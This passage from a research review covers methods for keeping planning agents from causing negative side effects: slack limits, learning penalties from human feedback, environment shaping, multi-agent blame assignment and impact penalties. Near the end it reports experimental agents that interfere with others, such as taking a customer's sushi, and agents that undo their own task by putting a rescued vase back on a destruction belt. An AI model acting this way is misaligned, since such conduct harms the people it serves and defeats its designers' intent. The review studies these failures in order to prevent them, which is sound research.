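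A later test in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, by Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, supports the arithmetic. In two grids, of 4×1 and 4×2 cells, a robot could give up 5 points to wrap the box before pushing it over the rug. The total slack was also 5, but with γ = 0.99 the robot could lose only 0.05 in any one state. The lexicographic method could not avoid dirtying the rug, even with perfect knowledge of the penalties.

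The remedy is to apply the slack to the whole policy, as *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, by Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, describes. The robot first solves the task without considering the penalty. It then minimises the expected penalty with a linear program like the one Zhang and colleagues used, with the added constraint that the total task loss not exceed δ. The detour loses 2.22 in total, so the constraint allows it. Miura and colleagues also say that the published rule can produce policies arbitrarily worse than the best one.

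The best policy may now involve chance. If the user allows a slack of only 1.11, half of what the detour needs, the robot does best by tossing a coin before each trip to decide whether to go around the rug. This keeps its average loss within the limit, but it still dirties the rug on about half of its trips. The user could insist on a policy without chance, but finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast on every large problem.

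### What each form of feedback teaches

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several ways of collecting the penalties. Their experiments used a penalty of 5 for mild side effects and 10 for severe ones. When feedback shows only that an action is unacceptable, the robot records the maximum penalty, 10.

| Feedback | What the person does | What the robot records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
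| Exact penalty | States the penalty for a randomly chosen action in a randomly chosen state | That penalty | People can rarely give an exact number |
| Strict approval | Rejects a randomly chosen action if it has any side effect | 10 if rejected, otherwise 0 | Mild effects look severe |
| Lenient approval | Rejects it only if the effect is severe | 10 if rejected, otherwise 0 | Mild effects look harmless |
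| Corrections | Watches the robot, stops it when it does something unacceptable and names a better action | 0 for the better action, 10 for all others in that state | Harmless alternatives look severe |
| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task a few times | 10 where the robot's own policy differs from the demonstration, 0 where it agrees | Differences of habit look like side effects |
| Exploration | Nothing | The penalty it receives after acting | The robot mostly learns about places near its usual route |

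Which kind of approval works better depends on the available routes. Suppose every route crosses either a delicate rug, which is a severe side effect, or a doormat, which is a mild one. A robot trained with strict approval penalizes both equally and has no reason to choose the doormat, while a robot trained with lenient approval chooses it. If another route crosses neither, the strictly trained robot takes it, but the leniently trained one may still cross the doormat because it has learned that this is harmless.

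Corrections have a similar problem when every action in a state has a side effect, because the person names the least harmful action and the robot records a penalty of 0 for it. From demonstrations, the robot learns nothing about states the person never visits. A demonstrated route can also exceed the robot's slack, so the robot learns that its own route is bad but can't take the demonstrated one.

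The methods also differ in how much effort they require from people. Corrections require constant supervision. Approval can be hard to give because the person has to judge a single action without knowing what the robot will do next. Demonstrations are probably easier, since the person just does the task. Exploration needs no supervision, but in the experiments it took place in a simulator that supplied the penalties. A designer has to program those penalties and won't include one for the rug if they never thought of it.

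### Box-pushing and driving experiments

The experiments used 15×15 grids. In the box-pushing task, each action took one unit of time, and the penalty for pushing the box depended on the surface. In the driving task, splashing through a puddle was a severe side effect if a pedestrian was nearby and a mild one otherwise. Each task had five layouts, and Saisubramanian and colleagues averaged the results over 100 trials of planning and execution. A program simulated the human feedback.

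When side effects were avoidable, the robot needed fewer examples with corrections than with any other type of feedback, because each correction showed it an acceptable action in a state on its route. Exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced side effects after 500 queries. Lenient approval did worse because the robot never learned about mild effects. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but more of them did not always help, because the robot saw too few examples of bad actions and had no information about states outside the demonstrations.

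The amount of random exploration made little difference to the results. The robot took a random action with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and otherwise followed its usual policy. Even at 0.9, it stayed mainly near its usual route, which is also where it most needed to know the penalties.

Even 500 queries are far too many for most people, and the largest budget was 7,000. Zhang and colleagues' robots needed only a few questions, although they already knew which changes to ask about. The box-pushing robot could probably manage with far fewer too, because its penalty model uses two features that have only six combinations if all harmless surfaces count as one type. A robot that asks about random states keeps asking about the same few combinations.

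The researchers tested unavoidable side effects only in box-pushing, since a car can always slow down. When side effects are unavoidable, the slack calculation returns infinity, so they set the slack to 15% of the expected task cost because the avoidable cases usually needed no more than that. The detour in the rug example needs about 28%, so 15% reflects the layouts in the experiments and may be too low elsewhere.

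Strict approval did worse in these tests, as expected when the robot must choose between mild and severe effects. Demonstrations did about as well as the other methods. Some damage remained whatever the robot learned, and a person would have to change the surroundings to prevent it, for example by removing the rug.

The researchers also varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated value in the avoidable cases. More slack tended to reduce the penalties, while the cost of the task changed very little. This is encouraging if the program applied the slack to whole policies. In later work from the same research group, however, Srivastava and colleagues gave the lexicographic method perfect knowledge of the penalties in similar 15×15 grids, and it still caused a side effect in about 97% of box-pushing runs and 100% of driving runs, with slacks of 15, 20 and 25%. These figures fit the published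 rule, so anyone using the method should apply the slack to the whole policy.

### Letting the robot choose the form of feedback

Each form of feedback misleads in its own way, so a robot may learn more from a mixture. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot choose where to ask for feedback and what kind to request. They added versions of approval and corrections in which the person also says how severe the side effect is, so the robot can distinguish a doormat from a delicate rug.

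They also included ranking and gaze feedback. In ranking, the person picks the safer of two actions, and the robot marks that one as acceptable and the other as unacceptable. It does this even when both are equally safe or unsafe and the choice is random. With gaze feedback, the robot compares the outcome of an action with where the person is looking, and treats a mismatch as a sign that the action is unacceptable.

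The robot decides which states to ask about by grouping those with similar features. In the vase task, for example, the groups are places without a vase, places with a vase on carpet and places with a vase on a hard floor. The robot asks about at least one state from each group in every round, so it wastes far fewer questions than it would by choosing states at random. It asks more questions about groups where the latest feedback contradicted its earlier predictions.

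To decide what kind of feedback to ask for, it gives each form f a score:

ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

ψ(f) is the probability that the person will give feedback in this form, and C(f) is the effort it takes. V_f measures how much the robot's predictions differ from the feedback after learning from it. In the second term, t is the number of the current round, n_f is how often the robot has received this form, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. This term favours forms the robot has rarely used. The paper describes V_f as information gain, which the robot should maximise. Yet V_f is in the denominator, so the printed formula favours forms whose feedback the robot already reproduces well.

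Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated tasks. In three of them, a robot crosses a city with grass and puddles, walks through a room with vases, or pushes a box past hazard zones. In the fourth, the Atari game Freeway, a chicken crosses a road. They report that the method's side-effect penalties were similar to or lower than those of the other ways of asking for feedback in all four tasks. The table shows the average cost of completing the task, where lower is better.

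| Method | City | Vases | Box | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows all penalties from the start | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 | 3,759.8 |
| Ignores side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 61,661.0 |
| Chooses feedback by estimating how reliably the person gives each form | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 | 71,716.6 |
| Adaptive method | 49.2 | 63.0 | 46.2 | 1,726.5 |

The paper concludes that the method doesn't substantially affect task performance, but its results only partly support this. Compared with a robot that ignores side effects, the adaptive robot's task cost was about 16% higher in the box task, 36% higher in the city and 75% higher in the room with vases. In that room, its cost was also higher than that of the robot that knew all the penalties, which suggests that it avoided some harmless places. Freeway has no such trade-off, because a car that hits the chicken also sets it back.

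These costs can rise so far because the adaptive robot has no slack limit and adds the task reward and the learned penalty with equal weights. A robot could combine adaptive questions with a slack limit, since the choice of questions doesn't depend on how the robot replans.

The experiments also showed that the order of feedback matters. In the box task, the robot did better with a small budget when demonstrations came before corrections, but in the room with vases it did better when corrections came first. A designer could hardly know in advance which order would work better, which is a good reason to let the robot adapt. However, the feedback came from simulations and, for Freeway, from recorded play. The method also assumes that people answer immediately and correctly, and that the robot already knows how willing they are to give each form of feedback.

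### Side effects that build up over a sequence of actions

A passenger may not mind if a self-driving car splashes through one puddle, but may object if it keeps doing it for half the trip. A fixed penalty for each splash can't represent this. A designer could add a counter to the car's state, but wouldn't know what to count without foreseeing the problem, and a larger state slows planning.

Srivastava and colleagues developed Controller-Assisted Safe Planning for these cases. The agent first collects complete trajectories, each labeled, for example, "no side effect", "mild" or "severe". From these it learns a finite state controller, a small set of nodes with rules for moving between them, which acts as a memory. After each action, the controller receives a few yes/no facts, such as whether there was a puddle, whether pedestrians were nearby and whether the car was going fast. It then either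 moves to another node or stays where it is. At the end of the trajectory, it predicts the severity of the side effect.

The agent learns the rules with expectation-maximisation. This algorithm repeatedly estimates which nodes the controller passed through in each training trip and then adjusts the rules to fit the labels better. A designer still has to choose the yes/no facts, so the controller can't learn about puddles if none of the facts are about them.

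For planning, the agent combines the controller's node u with the ordinary state s. It solves a linear program with occupancy measures y(u, s, a), which now count how often the agent expects to take action a in state s while the controller is at node u. Two constraints limit the policy:

- For each category c of side effect, the expected frequency must not exceed a threshold α_c.
- The total task loss must not exceed the slack.

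The slack applies to the whole policy, so the agent can use all of it on one action. In the tiny grids described earlier, it used all 5 points on wrapping the box and kept the rug clean.

In the larger experiments, dirtying up to 25% of the rug counted as a mild side effect and dirtying more counted as severe. For the car, driving fast through puddles on more than 25% of the route was mild, and doing so near pedestrians was severe. The eight-node box-pushing controller, learned from 75 trajectories, classified 91% of the test trajectories correctly. The seven-node driving controller, learned from 300 trajectories, classified 89% correctly. Srivastava's thesis on the same work, *Mitigating Negative Side Effects* (2023), reports that a nine-node driving controller did worse because it overfitted the training data.

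The next table shows how many of 10,000 simulated runs had a side effect, with a slack of 20% and thresholds of zero. In the single-action tests, all side effects had the same severity and the controllers had four nodes. For the sequence tests, the table counts only severe side effects.

| Test | No learning | Lexicographic method with perfect penalties | Controller-Assisted Safe Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
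| Box, single actions | 97% | 97% | 0% |
| Driving, single actions | 100% | 100% | 0.05% |
| Box, sequences | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Driving, sequences | 100% | 99% | 0% |

The sequence tests are a poor comparison because the lexicographic method was not designed for side effects of action sequences. The single-action tests are fairer, and they show just as large a difference. That difference probably comes more from how each method applies the slack than from the controller's memory.

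If thresholds are strict, there may be no policy that meets them. With a slack of 15%, the new method found no solution for box-pushing. But when Srivastava and colleagues raised the thresholds and kept the slack at 15%, the resulting policy caused no side effects. The controller may have wrongly predicted that this policy would occasionally cause side effects, in which case a threshold of zero would have excluded it. A user who gets no solution could therefore try a slightly higher threshold before giving up the task.

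In *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) also learn to recognise unsafe sequences, but they build the learned model into the planner with Lagrange multipliers, which turn limits into adjustable penalties. They report that their method scales well, works in both discrete and continuous environments, and outperforms the previous best method for side effects of single actions.

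### Damage during learning

Saisubramanian and colleagues limit their method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. One reason is that the robot puts its task first, so it will cause any side effect that it can't avoid within the slack. This may be acceptable if the robot dirties a rug, but not if it injures a pedestrian. They acknowledge that avoiding safety-critical effects would have to come before the task.

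Another reason is how the robot learns. A robot that explores the real world finds out about a side effect by causing it. A robot that learns from corrections starts with its original, harmful policy, and a person has to stop it in time. Controller-Assisted Safe Planning needs examples of whole trips with severe side effects, so if the data come from real trips, those side effects have already happened.

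A robot can learn from approval and demonstrations without damaging anything. A person can reject a proposed action before the robot takes it, or show the robot a safe route from the start. But to reject an action, the person has to foresee what it will do, and the robot has to ask about it first. If the robot asks about random actions, it may well damage something before it asks the relevant question.

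## Effects the model cannot predict and effects no plan avoids

The box-pushing robot could learn to avoid the rug only because its state included the type of surface. Saisubramanian and colleagues repeated the experiments without that information, so the robot's predictions depended only on whether it was pushing the box, and the car's only on its speed. Both became worse at avoiding side effects, because the same action in what looked like the same situation was only sometimes penalized. The robot can then learn at most an average penalty for pushing, which if anything discourages the longer route around the rug. The car can learn only to slow down everywhere or nowhere.

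More feedback won't solve this problem, because the robot's description of the world is incomplete. Even with a complete description, the robot can't avoid the side effect if every route to the goal crosses a rug.

### Models that are accurate enough for the task

In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen and colleagues extend their definition of a side effect from changes inside the planner's model to changes in the real world. A plan can therefore have side effects that do not appear in the model.

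A planner's model must be accurate enough for its plans to reach their goals. Since the 1970s, robots have also used execution monitoring, which checks whether a plan is still working while the robot carries it out. A robot whose model doesn't include dirt can pass both tests while ruining rugs as it moves a box. The box arrives as predicted, so the robot never finds a reason to correct its model.

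Klassen and colleagues propose several remedies. Programs that learn planning models should learn more of each action's effects than one task requires. The fluents a program invents from images should be able to describe possible side effects as well as the goals people are likely to state. Execution monitoring could keep track of side effects that have occurred or might occur. Planners could also draw on general knowledge about people's preferences and social norms.

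The agent can also generate several different plans and let the user pick one. A user who knows that boxes make rugs dirty can choose the route around the rug even if the robot's model doesn't represent dirt. This is the only one of these remedies that could prevent an effect the model can't represent, but it takes up the user's time and depends on the user thinking of the effect. Monitoring would often detect damage only after it has happened, and only if the robot has a sensor for it.

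The paper reports no tests of these ideas. It notes that standard planning competitions can't expose the problem because they assume that the state descriptions and goals are complete.

### Models that leave out unlikely outcomes

Designers sometimes simplify a good model because planning with every possible outcome takes too long. A reduced model keeps only some outcomes of each action, often just the most likely one. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) illustrates the danger with a robot that travels along a sidewalk next to a street. The robot has a 10% chance of sliding into the street when it moves fast and a 2% chance when it moves slowly. If the model keeps only the most likely outcome, the robot never slides, so moving fast appears to carry no risk. The resulting policy also has no action for the street, so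 a robot that slides has to stop there and replan.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein use "negative side effect" to mean only having to replan in an unsafe state, which is much narrower than the usual meaning. To avoid this, their planner uses the full model near danger and a simplified one elsewhere. A person first lists the features that make a state unsafe for replanning. The program then takes short random walks through the problem to estimate the probability of reaching an unsafe state. It uses the full model, with all outcomes, wherever that probability is at least 0.25.

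They compared this mixed model with one that kept only the most likely outcome and one that kept two outcomes per action. The tasks were charging an electric car, driving on a racetrack and sailing. The mixed model had the fewest side effects in 13 of the 16 sets of results and tied in one, but on one racetrack it averaged 17 side effects against 11.6 for the two-outcome model. Its plans cost 0.3% to 17% more than the best possible plans, while plans based only on the most likely outcomes cost 9% to 88% more. It still saved 21% to almost 100% of the planning time.

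These counts include only unsafe states for which the robot had no action ready. A robot that slides into the street but already has a plan for getting out adds nothing to the count, so a low count doesn't mean that the robot stays on the sidewalk. If the program looked only one move ahead, a 10% chance of sliding would fall below the 0.25 threshold, and the model would still leave it out. The method also requires a full model and a person who can identify the dangerous states. It helps with risks that designers know about but leave out to speed up planning, not with risks they didn't foresee, such as the rug.

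### Using word associations to suggest consequences

*Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (Summers Stay, 2018) suggests that knowledge learned from text might help with consequences that nobody entered in the model. Hand-built databases of common sense are brittle. A database may contain the fact that gasoline causes a fire hazard, yet return nothing when queried about what gasoline tends to do, unless someone has added a rule connecting the two wordings.

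Programs such as word2vec instead represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it in a large collection of text. Words with similar contexts have similar vectors, and the difference between two vectors can represent a relation between the words. Suppose a finger is on a cutting board, and people use knives on cutting boards. Adding the two relations gives

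(board − finger) + (knife − board) = knife − finger

Summers Stay reads the result as "the finger could be affected by the knife", a danger that no entry in the database mentions. However, this sum works for any three words. The warning comes from the rule that tools can affect anything on the surface where people use them, and a system still has to get that rule from somewhere.

Summers Stay's own demonstrations were all about words. For example, a search for rhyming phrases close in meaning to "pillow" found "head bed". The program did badly on an analogy. If a blueberry corresponds to a blue jay, a strawberry should correspond to a red bird such as a cardinal, but the program returned a raccoon and a list of birds with no tendency to be red, because newspapers rarely mention the colour of familiar things. More worryingly for safety, the words closest to "safe" included "unsafe" and "dangerous",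 since opposites appear in similar contexts. He suggested correcting this by giving opposites negative weights.

He did not build a planner, so there is no evidence that the method prevents side effects. He also expected agents to learn most physical consequences by acting in a safe play environment, not from text. Large language models are now a much richer source of associations, but an association from any source can still only suggest a possible consequence. Something else has to establish whether the plan would cause it.

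### Refusing or doing the least harm

Suppose the robot's model is complete, but a rug covers the whole floor. The robot can refuse the task, do it with as little harm as possible, or get someone to change the room.

Zhang and colleagues' robot refuses the task once it has proved that no safe policy exists. This respects the user's prohibitions but leaves the box unmoved. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider refusal unsuitable when people expect the agent to finish its task and limit the damage. Their robot does the least harm it can within its slack.

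To do the least harm, a robot has to know which harms are worse. Locked features don't include this ranking, so Zhang and colleagues' robot couldn't choose between a doormat and a delicate rug even if it were allowed to compromise. Refusing to act is therefore the better default when the robot doesn't know how serious an effect is, or when nobody can undo it, but it is too strict once the user has said that some dirt is acceptable.

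### Changing the environment

Neither response both gets the box across the room and keeps the rug clean, but a person could easily make both possible by covering the rug. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) turns this kind of change into an algorithm. People already change buildings to suit robots. Amazon, for example, covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare.

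The algorithm involves a robot and a designer, who is usually the user. They share a map of the environment, and the designer has a list of possible modifications, each with a cost.

1. The robot plans as usual and gives the designer a few sample trajectories.
2. The designer works out the robot's policy from these and estimates its side-effect penalty. If the penalty is low enough, they stop.
3. Otherwise, the designer picks the modification with the highest score, which is the reduction in penalty minus the cost of the modification. This score assumes that the robot keeps its current policy.
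4. The robot replans on the modified map. If it can no longer complete the task within its slack, it returns no trajectories and the designer discards the modification.
5. If it can, the designer estimates the penalty of the new policy and repeats the process, always modifying the original map. The algorithm keeps the version with the lowest penalty.

It stops when the penalty is acceptable, no options are left, or making no change has the highest score.

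In the box-pushing experiments, covering the rug subtracted 0.2 per unit of area from the designer's score, and removing it subtracted 0.4. Suppose the rug covers 12 cells and the robot crosses three of them, with a penalty of 5 for each. Either change avoids a penalty of 15, so covering the rug scores 15 − 2.4 = 12.6 and removing it scores 15 − 4.8 = 10.2. The designer therefore covers it. The designer could also block access to the rug, which would make the robot look for a detour, but would discard this option if the detour exceeded the slack.

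The robot's model doesn't need to represent rugs. Covering the rug changes nothing in that model, so the robot's policy stays the same and its task takes no longer. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call such a modification policy-preserving. Moving the rug out of the robot's way also preserves the policy, but the robot may dirty the rug if it later takes a different route, which a cover would prevent.

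If the designer knows the robot's exact policy, the penalty in the final environment is guaranteed to be no higher than in the original, and the robot can still complete its task within the slack. But the penalty may remain above the level the designer wanted, because every modification on the list either reduces it too little or is too expensive.

### How well the modifications worked

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested the algorithm in simulation. In the box-pushing task, the room contained a rug and a vase, the slack was zero, and the designer had 24 possible modifications. With at most five sample trajectories, the designer found a policy-preserving modification that avoided side effects. The results were similar when every route in the original room had side effects. A designer who considered only three sufficiently different modifications did about as well as one who considered all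 24.

Learning from feedback did worse in these tests, but the test conditions favoured environment shaping. The robot had no slack, so it couldn't take a longer route whatever it learned, and its state didn't include the rug. The results show that shaping works under these conditions, but they don't show that it is generally better than feedback.

In the driving task, potholes gave passengers a bumpy ride, and deep ones could damage the car. The designer could fill potholes or lower the speed limit. According to the 2022 paper by Saisubramanian and colleagues, a designer who considered every modification avoided all side effects after seeing ten trajectories, with a slack of 25%. A designer who considered only four modifications reduced the side effects but did not eliminate them.

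The 2021 paper also tested 10 to 300 cars at once, adding up their penalty reductions. One modification can help every car, whereas a person giving feedback has to supervise each car separately. The reduction in side effects was substantial as the number of cars grew. With 300 cars, the search took about 750 seconds, or 490 if the designer considered only four modifications.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest lowering the speed limit on quiet roads and filling potholes on busy ones, but their scoring formula favors the lower limit however many cars use the road. It assigns a cost of 0.5 per pothole to lowering the limit and 2 to filling, so the lower limit always scores higher for the same potholes. Only the slack can rule it out. The score omits the time that drivers lose, and a city using the method would do better to include that time in the cost.

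A program played the designer in all these experiments. Real users may misjudge what the robot will do on trips they haven't seen, or lack the skill to make a modification. A permanent change can also get in the way of other agents or cause new side effects when the robot does a different task.

### What users said they would accept

In the 2021 paper, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed people on whether they would help. They recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and invited 300 of them to the main survey. They analysed 180 valid responses for each of two scenarios.

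| | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 77% (water sprayed on a wall) | 88% (bumpy ride), 57% (hard braking) |
| Trust in the system unaffected | 52% | 51% |
| Trust may fall if the problem continues | 34% | 43% |
| Would make the suggested modification | 74% (protective sheet) | 92.5% (pothole sensor that limits speed) |
| Would pay for it, among those willing to make it | 64% ($10) | 62% ($50) |

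The 92.5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sensor that slows the car is an addition to the car, not a change to the road. The sheet is a better test. About three quarters of respondents would put one down, but only about 48% would also pay $10 for it. These are answers to hypothetical questions, and people may be less patient with a robot they live with.

The survey also asked whether people would accept slower behaviour or a longer route to avoid side effects. In *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, a talk on this research, Saisubramanian reports that people were generally willing, especially with cars, since human drivers also take detours to avoid bumpy roads. The slides give no percentages, so a designer can use them to justify allowing some slack but not to decide how much.

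### Side effects that several agents cause together

So far, each side effect has been caused by one agent. In a warehouse, one robot can carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor without bothering anyone, but several robots doing so at once block the way for people. Each robot could check its own plan and find nothing wrong. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a method for such cases.

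Each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor then calculates the penalty for their combined actions. If the penalty is too high, the RECON algorithm divides it among the robots according to how much each could have reduced it, and each robot replans separately using its share. This avoids planning for every combination of robots and actions. The robots still put their tasks ahead of reducing the penalty, and they use the same published slack rule that prevented the box-pushing robot from taking its detour.

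To calculate robot i's share, RECON considers alternative states that differ only in shared features that this robot controls, such as the size of its shelf. Everyone's location stays the same. Let R(s) be the joint penalty in state s, R* the highest possible penalty, and m_i the lowest penalty among robot i's alternatives. The robot's score and its share of the penalty are

b_i = ½ (R* + ε + R(s) − m_i)

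B_i = R(s) · b_i / (sum of all robots' scores)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose three robots are in a corridor, two with large shelves and one with a small shelf. The penalty is 4 for one large shelf, 6 for two and 7 for three. If either robot with a large shelf had carried a small one instead, the penalty would have been 4, so each of those robots has a score of ½ (7 + 6 − 4) = 4.5. The third robot's only alternative was to carry a large shelf, which would have raised the penalty to 7, so its score is ½ (7 + 6 − 7) = 3. Dividing the actual penalty of 6 in proportion to these scores gives 2.25 to each robot with a large shelf and 1.5 to the third.

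The robots with large shelves rightly get more blame, but the third robot, whose shelf blocks nobody, still gets a quarter of the total. This happens because R* is part of every robot's score, which keeps the scores positive but makes them more alike. If the highest possible penalty were much larger than the current one, the shares would be almost equal. The ranking of the robots is therefore more informative than the exact shares.

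The shares apply only to states that the robots' original policies reach. A robot that changes its route may meet other robots in a new corridor, a situation for which it has no penalty. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore also train a program on the calculated shares to predict penalties in new situations. One version adds the alternative states to the training data.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in a warehouse, a kitchen where food has to stay away from the garbage, and a seabed where robots carrying chemical samples can damage coral. With 25 robots, they ranked the robots by blame and replanned for between 10% and 100% of them. Replanning for a limited number was enough to reduce the side effects, so they replanned for half the robots in tests with up to 100. RECON and its variants consistently had lower penalties than two earlier approaches they had adapted to the problem.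 For 100 robots, the version with the extra training data took about 6 minutes on the seabed and 19 in the warehouse, but almost five hours in the kitchen.

In another test, two small wheeled robots called TurtleBots moved through a space where some side effects were unavoidable. Without blame assignment, 40% of the states they passed through had side effects, compared with 10% under RECON with the extra training data. With a method adapted from *Be Considerate*, the figure was 47%. The joint penalty was small with so few robots, so each robot did less to avoid side effects.

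The monitor in these experiments already had a correct formula for the joint penalty, so the method divides up a known side effect rather than discovering a new one. The method also assumes that the robots never affect one another's movements or tasks, which simplifies planning but is unrealistic in a crowded corridor.

RECON uses blame only as a number for replanning. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on dangers from interacting AI systems, lists moral responsibility and legal liability for harms that no single system caused as subjects that need more work. *AgentForesight* (2026) assigns blame in teams of language-model agents as they work. After each step, its auditor either lets the team continue or raises an alarm that identifies the error, where it occurred and which agent made it. This method suits failures that begin with one agent's decisive mistake, but no robot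 has made such a mistake in the blocked corridor case.

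## Comparison with impact penalties and inferred preferences

Almost every method so far needs somebody to point out what matters by writing prohibitions, listing other people's goals, answering questions or giving feedback. Impact penalties are meant to avoid this. The designer adds a term to the reward that discourages the agent from changing much of anything, in the hope that it will then do little damage. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe the aim as getting an AI to do its task and "do nothing else", and say that low impact is hard to formalize. Two related methods infer what people want, one from the state in which they left their surroundings and the other from the reward function they wrote.

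### Reward minus impact

At each step, an agent with an impact penalty receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the task reward, s_{t+1} is the state after the agent's action, and s′_{t+1} is the baseline state. The function d measures how far s_{t+1} deviates from the baseline, and β sets the weight of that deviation relative to the task reward.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) prefer a penalty to a prohibition, because an agent that must never do anything irreversible can't break eggs to make an omelette. Under a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the harm of breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking into a vase don't outweigh the harm of breaking it. This depends on β, the weight on the penalty. If breaking the eggs and breaking the vase each have a deviation of 0.5,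 the omelette is worth 50 points and the shortcut is worth 1, then β must be between 2 and 100.

The baseline in an early proposal, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), is the world in which nobody ever turns the AI on. This baseline is easy to describe but hard to write as a policy, so most later work gives the agent a "do nothing" action and builds the baseline from that.

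### Relative reachability

One way to measure deviation is by how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. In a world without chance, the reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = γ_r^N

where N is the number of steps on the quickest way from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. If there is no way to y, the reachability is 0. The simplest penalty is then 1 − R(s_t; s′_t), the unreachability of the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the others.

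Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

For each state s, the agent calculates how much harder s is to reach from the current state than from the baseline, counting any improvement as zero. It then averages these values over all states.

The difference shows up in a small grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route pushes the box permanently into a corner. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Even the push to the right is irreversible in the strict sense, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box after pushing it back. On a scale from 0 (the unsafe route) to 1 (the safe route), agents with the unreachability penalty scored 0, and agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

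Relative reachability is still not very sensitive to large amounts of damage. Suppose a room contains 100 vases that the agent can break but not mend, and γ_r is 1. Breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, and breaking seven raises it to 0.99. Breaking the other 93 adds less than 0.01 in total. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value and learning the weights from human feedback, but collecting that feedback takes some of the human effort that the penalty was meant to save.

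The exact calculation is also impractical outside small grids because it covers every pair of states. Zhang and colleagues' 6×6 grid with ten carpets would already have almost 1.4 billion pairs.

### What to compare the world with

The natural baseline is the agent's starting state, but this gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things. Turner called this clinginess in his work on whitelisting, and Krakovna and colleagues call it interference. In their example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. The agent takes the sushi off the belt if it is given a relative reachability penalty with the starting state as baseline, because every state with sushi becomes unreachable once the customer has eaten it.

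The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent does not interfere. But this baseline can make the agent undo the benefit of its own task. In another test, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt that would carry it to destruction. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the rescued vase is whole. After collecting its reward, it puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

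The stepwise inaction baseline resembles Turner's pair of simulations for whitelisting. The agent compares its last action only with doing nothing at that step, and runs both simulations onward to catch delayed effects. It incurs the penalty for the rescue once and gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

The table gives the results for relative reachability with γ_r = 0.99.

| Baseline | Sushi | Rescued vase | Box |
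|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi | Leaves the vase safe | Takes the safe route |
| Inaction from the start | Leaves the sushi | Puts the vase back on the belt | Takes the safe route |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the vase safe | Takes the safe route |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the rescued vase test. These two tests therefore mainly show the harm a badly chosen penalty can do, and only the box test shows a penalty preventing damage.

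The stepwise baseline can also leave an agent with no reason to prevent harm it has already set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is rightly penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Once it is outside, however, the vase will break by default, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with one where the vase is intact, so the agent goes back to close the door.

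The 2020 paper therefore recommends inaction from the start as the baseline, but its experiments leave out the vase on the belt, where that baseline had failed two years earlier. An agent that restores the baseline is right to do so with the door but not with the vase, and the only difference is that saving the vase was the task. A designer could fix the vase case by giving the reward only at the end, and only if the vase is still whole, but would have to foresee the problem.

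Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. An agent driving on a winding road would crash whenever it stopped acting, so a stepwise penalty would not count coffee it spilled in the car, because the crash would have spilled the coffee too. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to define such a policy for each kind of task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, trace the main difficulties of impact penalties to fundamental design decisions such as the choice of baseline, and conclude that important challenges remain despite promising early results.

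### Attainable utility preservation

Some damage matters because it limits what the agent can do later. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) considers a factory robot whose designers correct its reward function whenever they notice a mistake. A correction does no good if the robot has already wrecked the machine it needs for the corrected task. The designers don't know what the correct reward function is, so the robot tries to preserve its ability to pursue a set of other reward functions, which may be random.

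Let Q_i(s, a) be the highest total reward the agent could earn under the i-th auxiliary reward function after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent the reward

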